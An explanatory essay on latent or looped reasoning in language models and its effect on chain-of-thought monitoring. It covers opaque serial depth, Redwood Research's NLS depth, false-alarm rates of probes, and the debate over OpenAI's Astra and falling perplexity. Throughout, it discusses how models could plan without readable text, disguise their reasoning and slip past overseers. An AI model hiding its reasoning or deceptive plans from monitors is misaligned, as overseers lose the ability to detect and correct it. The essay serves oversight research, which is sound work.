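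If the next multiplier is 10, running values of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model doesn't need to distinguish them. A value missing from the readout may therefore be missing from the model too, in which case there is no alien encoding of it to find.

Drift would support the claim that latent reasoning is alien only if it caused readouts of the state to fail while the model kept working. None of these experiments found that. Ouro's answers got worse when it ran for more recurrent steps than it was trained on, and in Liang and colleagues' model, the readout still worked after the state had stopped being useful.

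The evidence is thin, though, because Blayney and colleagues mainly tracked attention in their long runs of Ouro. A more direct test would apply the lenses fitted to Ouro's four trained loops to loops 5 to 8, on questions the model still answers correctly. Huginn's lenses for loops 8 and 12 were almost identical, as expected once a state has settled, so they would probably still work at loop 100. If Ouro's old lenses failed but newly fitted ones worked, interpretability researchers could deal with drift by refitting the lenses. Drift would be a much more serious problem if the new lenses failed too.

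## Whether more reasoning without text matters even if the features are familiar

The length of a latent chain can change what an overseer can find out, even if the chain never drifts and uses only features that researchers already know. In that case, the argument would be right that latent reasoning differs from an ordinary forward pass only in length.

A longer chain may help an overseer who wants to know whether a model ever considered deceiving a user, because a probe has more hidden states in which to detect the idea. But the probe also has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly fires on one hidden state in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise a false alarm on about one token in eleven in a 94-layer model, and about twice per token in a chain of 2,000 layer applications. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real cases.

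The longer a chain of reasoning is, the harder it is to interpret all of it correctly. An overseer who interprets each step correctly 95% of the time will get a 10-step chain entirely right about 60% of the time, and a 100-step chain less than 1% of the time. This model is rough because one misread step may not matter and a knowledgeable reader can fill some gaps. Recognizing the features also isn't enough to understand how the steps fit together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable state is only a snapshot of part of a computation, whereas written reasoning often includes the connections too, because models learned to write by imitating people.

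Longer reasoning without text matters mainly because it reduces how much a model has to write down. An ordinary transformer has to write a token to continue a computation beyond its last layer, so overseers have some reason to expect readable reasoning on hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, warned that this opportunity to monitor models may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. If a model can reason for longer without writing tokens, overseers have less reason to expect readable reasoning, even if every feature the model uses is familiar.

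### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without a human-readable step. To measure it, they describe the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output, so operations that run at the same time aren't added together. They use this measure instead of counting layers because it isn't obvious what counts as a layer, and an attention layer does more work in sequence than a single matrix multiplication.

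Adding four numbers, for instance, has a depth of 2, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. A unit that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a function to the total has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. With 4,000 inputs, its depth would be 14. Widening a network therefore adds little depth compared with adding layers.

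The full definition is

opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(f_u), over all readable points u

Here f_u is the function that computes the content of u from the nearest readable points before it, and Depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes this function. The definition excludes circuits so large that they could simply look up every answer. Nobody can search through all the remaining circuits, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary open model from Google, the bound on a text of T tokens is

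11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

At 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20.

Other designs limit depth less. Continuous thoughts multiply the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps. Recurrent layers that carry a state along the text add some depth for every token. If a model can save hidden states in lasting memory, then read, process and rewrite them, neither its size nor the length of the text limits the depth.

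Complexity theory gives some reason to care about limits on how much a model can reason without text. If widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits can't solve certain planning problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time with enough sequential steps. However, these results describe how difficulty grows with problem size, and they don't identify a depth at which a model could start to plan something dangerous without writing.

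The measure also depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat continuous thoughts as unreadable in their calculation, but they allow that the logit lens might make them readable, which would reduce the depth to that of a single pass. To decide whether a state is readable, they suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone. They also suggest asking whether training mainly pushed the state to imitate human text or to look good to people.

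Coconut and CODI show how these tests can disagree. Their thoughts often contain recognisable numbers, which would help someone answer questions about the reasoning, but nobody trained the thoughts to imitate text. Someone therefore has to decide whether latent reasoning is alien before calculating opaque serial depth, so the measure can't settle that question.

### A fixed rule for what counts as text

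Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replace most of this judgement with a rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They call their version NLS depth. A step counts as readable if the model outputs tokens there and those tokens got their meaning from pretraining on human-made material. Training also must not treat the tokens as continuous values when adjusting the model, which Coconut's training does with its thoughts.

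Under this rule, continuous thoughts never count as readable, however well a lens decodes them. Written reasoning counts as readable even if later training has made it illegible. Developers can therefore calculate NLS depth before they train a model, but the measure leaves out the interpretability evidence that the argument relies on.

For an ordinary transformer, NLS depth is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ hidden size + log₂ text length + 17)

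with both logarithms rounded up. Take a model with 64 layers, hidden states of 5,000 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. The part in brackets is 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the depth is 64 × 86 = 5,504. The table shows what happens when one feature of this model changes:

| Change | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,504 |
| Text twice as long | 5,568 |
| Hidden states twice as large | 5,760 |
| All 64 layers run twice | 11,008 |
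| 10 continuous thoughts | 55,040 |
| 100 continuous thoughts | 550,400 |

These figures aren't comparable with the ones for Gemma, because the two groups allow different operations in their circuits.

No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The example model would pass 17,000 on its fourth continuous thought.

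Redwood Research accepts much of the argument as it applies to looped models, because its researchers expect depth to be a decent guide to how worrying such a model is. But ordinary models have grown deeper so slowly that even doubling a model's depth through looping would match years of that growth.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth for its number of layers because it performs long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the definition of NLS depth. Kimi-K3 also has a high depth per layer, but Redwood thinks the architectural change behind this is a somewhat legitimate concern.

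### How many passes make 10,000 operations

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts more coarsely, including only "heavy" operations such as matrix multiplications. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from 2025, has 94 layers. Each layer performs three heavy operations in sequence in its attention part and two in its MLP, so one forward pass has 94 × 5 = 470.

The post takes its definition of neuralese from the researcher Fabien Roger, who would still call a model text-based if it never performs more than 100,000 heavy operations in a row without a readable step. The post lowers this limit to 10,000, since even that would be a big departure from current models. If each latent step is a pass of 470 operations, then

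10,000 / 470 ≈ 21 passes

100,000 / 470 ≈ 213 passes

An ordinary reasoning model can do far more than this in total, but it produces a readable token after every 470 heavy operations. It would write about 2,130 tokens while performing a million of them.

On the same count, GPT-2 with six continuous thoughts performs about 420 heavy operations before its answer, fewer than Qwen3-235B performs in one ordinary pass. Huginn's 132 layer applications come to 660 operations, and the larger Ouro's 192 come to 960. This supports the claim that these models' depth is not different in kind from that of ordinary models. But the encouraging results from reading them come from chains at most about twice as long as one pass through a large ordinary model, so they are little evidence of how readable a chain of 10,000 operations would be.

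### Less writing or harder problems

In the discussion under Arike's review of latent reasoning, nostalgebraist questioned whether a model that can do more in each pass would write less. Larger models already do in one pass some reasoning that smaller ones had to write out. GPT-4 could presumably solve some problems without writing out the steps that GPT-3.5 needed, but people didn't ask GPT-4 for less written reasoning. They gave it harder problems, which it still needed to work through in text.

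Latent steps might similarly add to written reasoning instead of replacing it. In nostalgebraist's view, the important question is how much we can learn from the chain of thought of the best model developers can build, when that model writes out as much reasoning as works best for it. It matters less that a weaker model would have reached its own, worse conclusions more legibly.

Huginn provided a little evidence for this. It gained more from written reasoning on grade-school mathematics than the models its developers compared it with, and its gain grew with extra loops. nostalgebraist was wary of reading much into the result. Arike found the comparison odd because the larger OLMo models, which should have benefited from writing out their steps, didn't benefit at all. He also pointed out that plain GPT-2 had gained about 26 points from written reasoning in Coconut's experiments, which made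 Huginn's gain look less impressive.

Arike agreed that comparing just two very different models at equal ability makes little sense. But developers may be able to choose from a larger group of models with similar core abilities and different maximum depths. He would then prefer the model with the least expressive forward pass that still performs acceptably, provided its written reasoning is equally faithful. Even if all the models write about the same amount on average, the less expressive model has less capacity to form a deceptive plan without writing it down.

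Both points can be right, because they concern different tasks. If latent steps add to written reasoning, overseers will still see plenty of text on the hardest problems. But problems that a model once had to work through in writing may now fit inside a single pass, and a harmful plan doesn't become harder as the model becomes more capable. So overseers could stop seeing some plans even while total written reasoning grows.

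OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* offers some support for Arike's preference. It reports that longer chains of thought are typically more monitorable, meaning that an overseer can more reliably use them to detect things such as misbehaviour. Still, a long chain may omit the most important step.

Arike's preference applies to ordinary models too. If a larger transformer can do more in one pass, he has the same reason to avoid it when a smaller one would suffice. nostalgebraist also asked how latent models compare with ordinary ones given equal computing power, since a developer who has the compute for extra latent steps could build a bigger transformer instead. For oversight, it is therefore often fairest to compare a looped model with a larger ordinary one, rather than with the same model without loops.

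### The alarm over Astra

The Information's source said that recurrent depth had improved Astra's answers, but that less of the thinking in Astra and models like it would be visible as a result. The publication added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself. Some people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique much further.

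Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Hashim quotes, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In his fuller statement, in *Astra is hard to monitor*, he inferred from the reporting that Astra used only limited recurrence and still relied on written reasoning. He was mainly worried that developers would increase the recurrence until models did nearly all their reasoning in hidden states.

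Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first called the news very bad if true. After Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Larsen called this great news, because the increase in opaque serial depth seemed minor. He still urged companies to go no further until alignment and interpretability tools improve. His change of mind fits the argument, since he objected to the length of the unwritten computation, not the reuse of layers. Steven Adler, by contrast, thought OpenAI would be crossing one of the industry's few red lines by training such a model at all.

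OpenAI's staff conceded that Astra is harder to monitor, but mostly didn't blame its architecture. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architectural changes or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. A few days after the first reports, Pachocki (2026) discussed the longer trend in *An Alien Mind*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes passages where he says that models increasingly mix reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, that they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that better pretraining makes them much smarter without written reasoning.

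OpenAI's staff deny that Astra is a neuralese model, but outsiders don't know GPT-4's exact depth, so they can't turn "within a factor of two" into a number. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could have up to 200, or about 1,000 heavy operations per token, which is still a tenth of the stricter limit for neuralese. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice has developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

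The clearest evidence about Astra comes from tests of its behaviour. OpenAI's system card, its safety report on the model, includes a test of controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the content or form of its reasoning. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. This is a big change, but it concerns control over written reasoning, which extra depth would not necessarily improve.

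A test by the UK's AI Security Institute bears more directly on depth. The institute estimated the longest mathematics task, measured by the time people need, that a model can do reliably without writing any reasoning. Its estimate for Astra was about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that only 5 to 9 minutes would be expected from Astra's general ability, and argues that something else must explain the rest. But that range is one commentator's extrapolation, and the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training. The institute later reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

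### Better prediction and extra depth

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined the causes more systematically. It found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI's researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

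Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A developer can lower perplexity without adding recurrence, for example by training a larger model on more data.

OpenAI's perplexity has fallen much faster since February 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published measurements for the company's models, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to them. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity itself rose from about 2% to about 14%. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity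 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. It adds that little held-out text was used and that changes in how models divide text into tokens can affect the scores.

Astra's case is hard to interpret because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly in the same year that the company reportedly introduced looping. Either change could have increased how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The two causes may also overlap, because extra loops can help a model predict text. Looping could therefore account for some of the effect that researchers attribute to lower perplexity.

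draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lower perplexity reliably leads to better unwritten reasoning, and that architectural changes such as looping can improve it further. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a humorous AI-written summary of the post, Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark. Barlark adds that Astra looks normal in OpenAI's analysis because OpenAI included it when fitting the trend.

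A joke site is a poor source for a precise number, but the objection to the trend line is sound. Including an unusual model in the data pulls the line toward that model, which makes it look less unusual. It would be fairer to fit the line only to earlier models and then check where Astra falls. Even then, a high score wouldn't show that looping was responsible, because Astra's training may have differed from theirs in many other ways.

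The perplexity results partly support the argument, because ordinary improvements in pretraining also move reasoning out of the text. Anyone who opposes looping for that reason should worry about better ordinary models too. OpenAI's finding about architecture supports the critics, because it suggests that some designs can increase unwritten reasoning beyond the increase that comes from better prediction. If Korbak was right about Astra, looping contributed little there, but Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's. A small effect at that depth wouldn't rule out a large one after 20 or 200 passes.

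To separate the two causes, a developer could train a shallow ordinary model and a looped one to the same perplexity and compare how well they reason without writing. They could also train a third model, with as many ordinary layers as the looped one has layer applications, to test whether reusing layers matters or only the depth. If the two deep models did equally well and both beat the shallow one, the result would support the argument's claim that looping is just extra depth, and also the view that extra depth makes written reasoning less necessary.

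Redwood Research wants developers to publish NLS depth alongside direct tests of monitorability and of reasoning without a chain of thought. Depth alone wouldn't reflect improvements from better pretraining, since two models with the same number of layers can differ enormously in what they do with them. Direct tests can detect those improvements, but only once the developer has trained the model.
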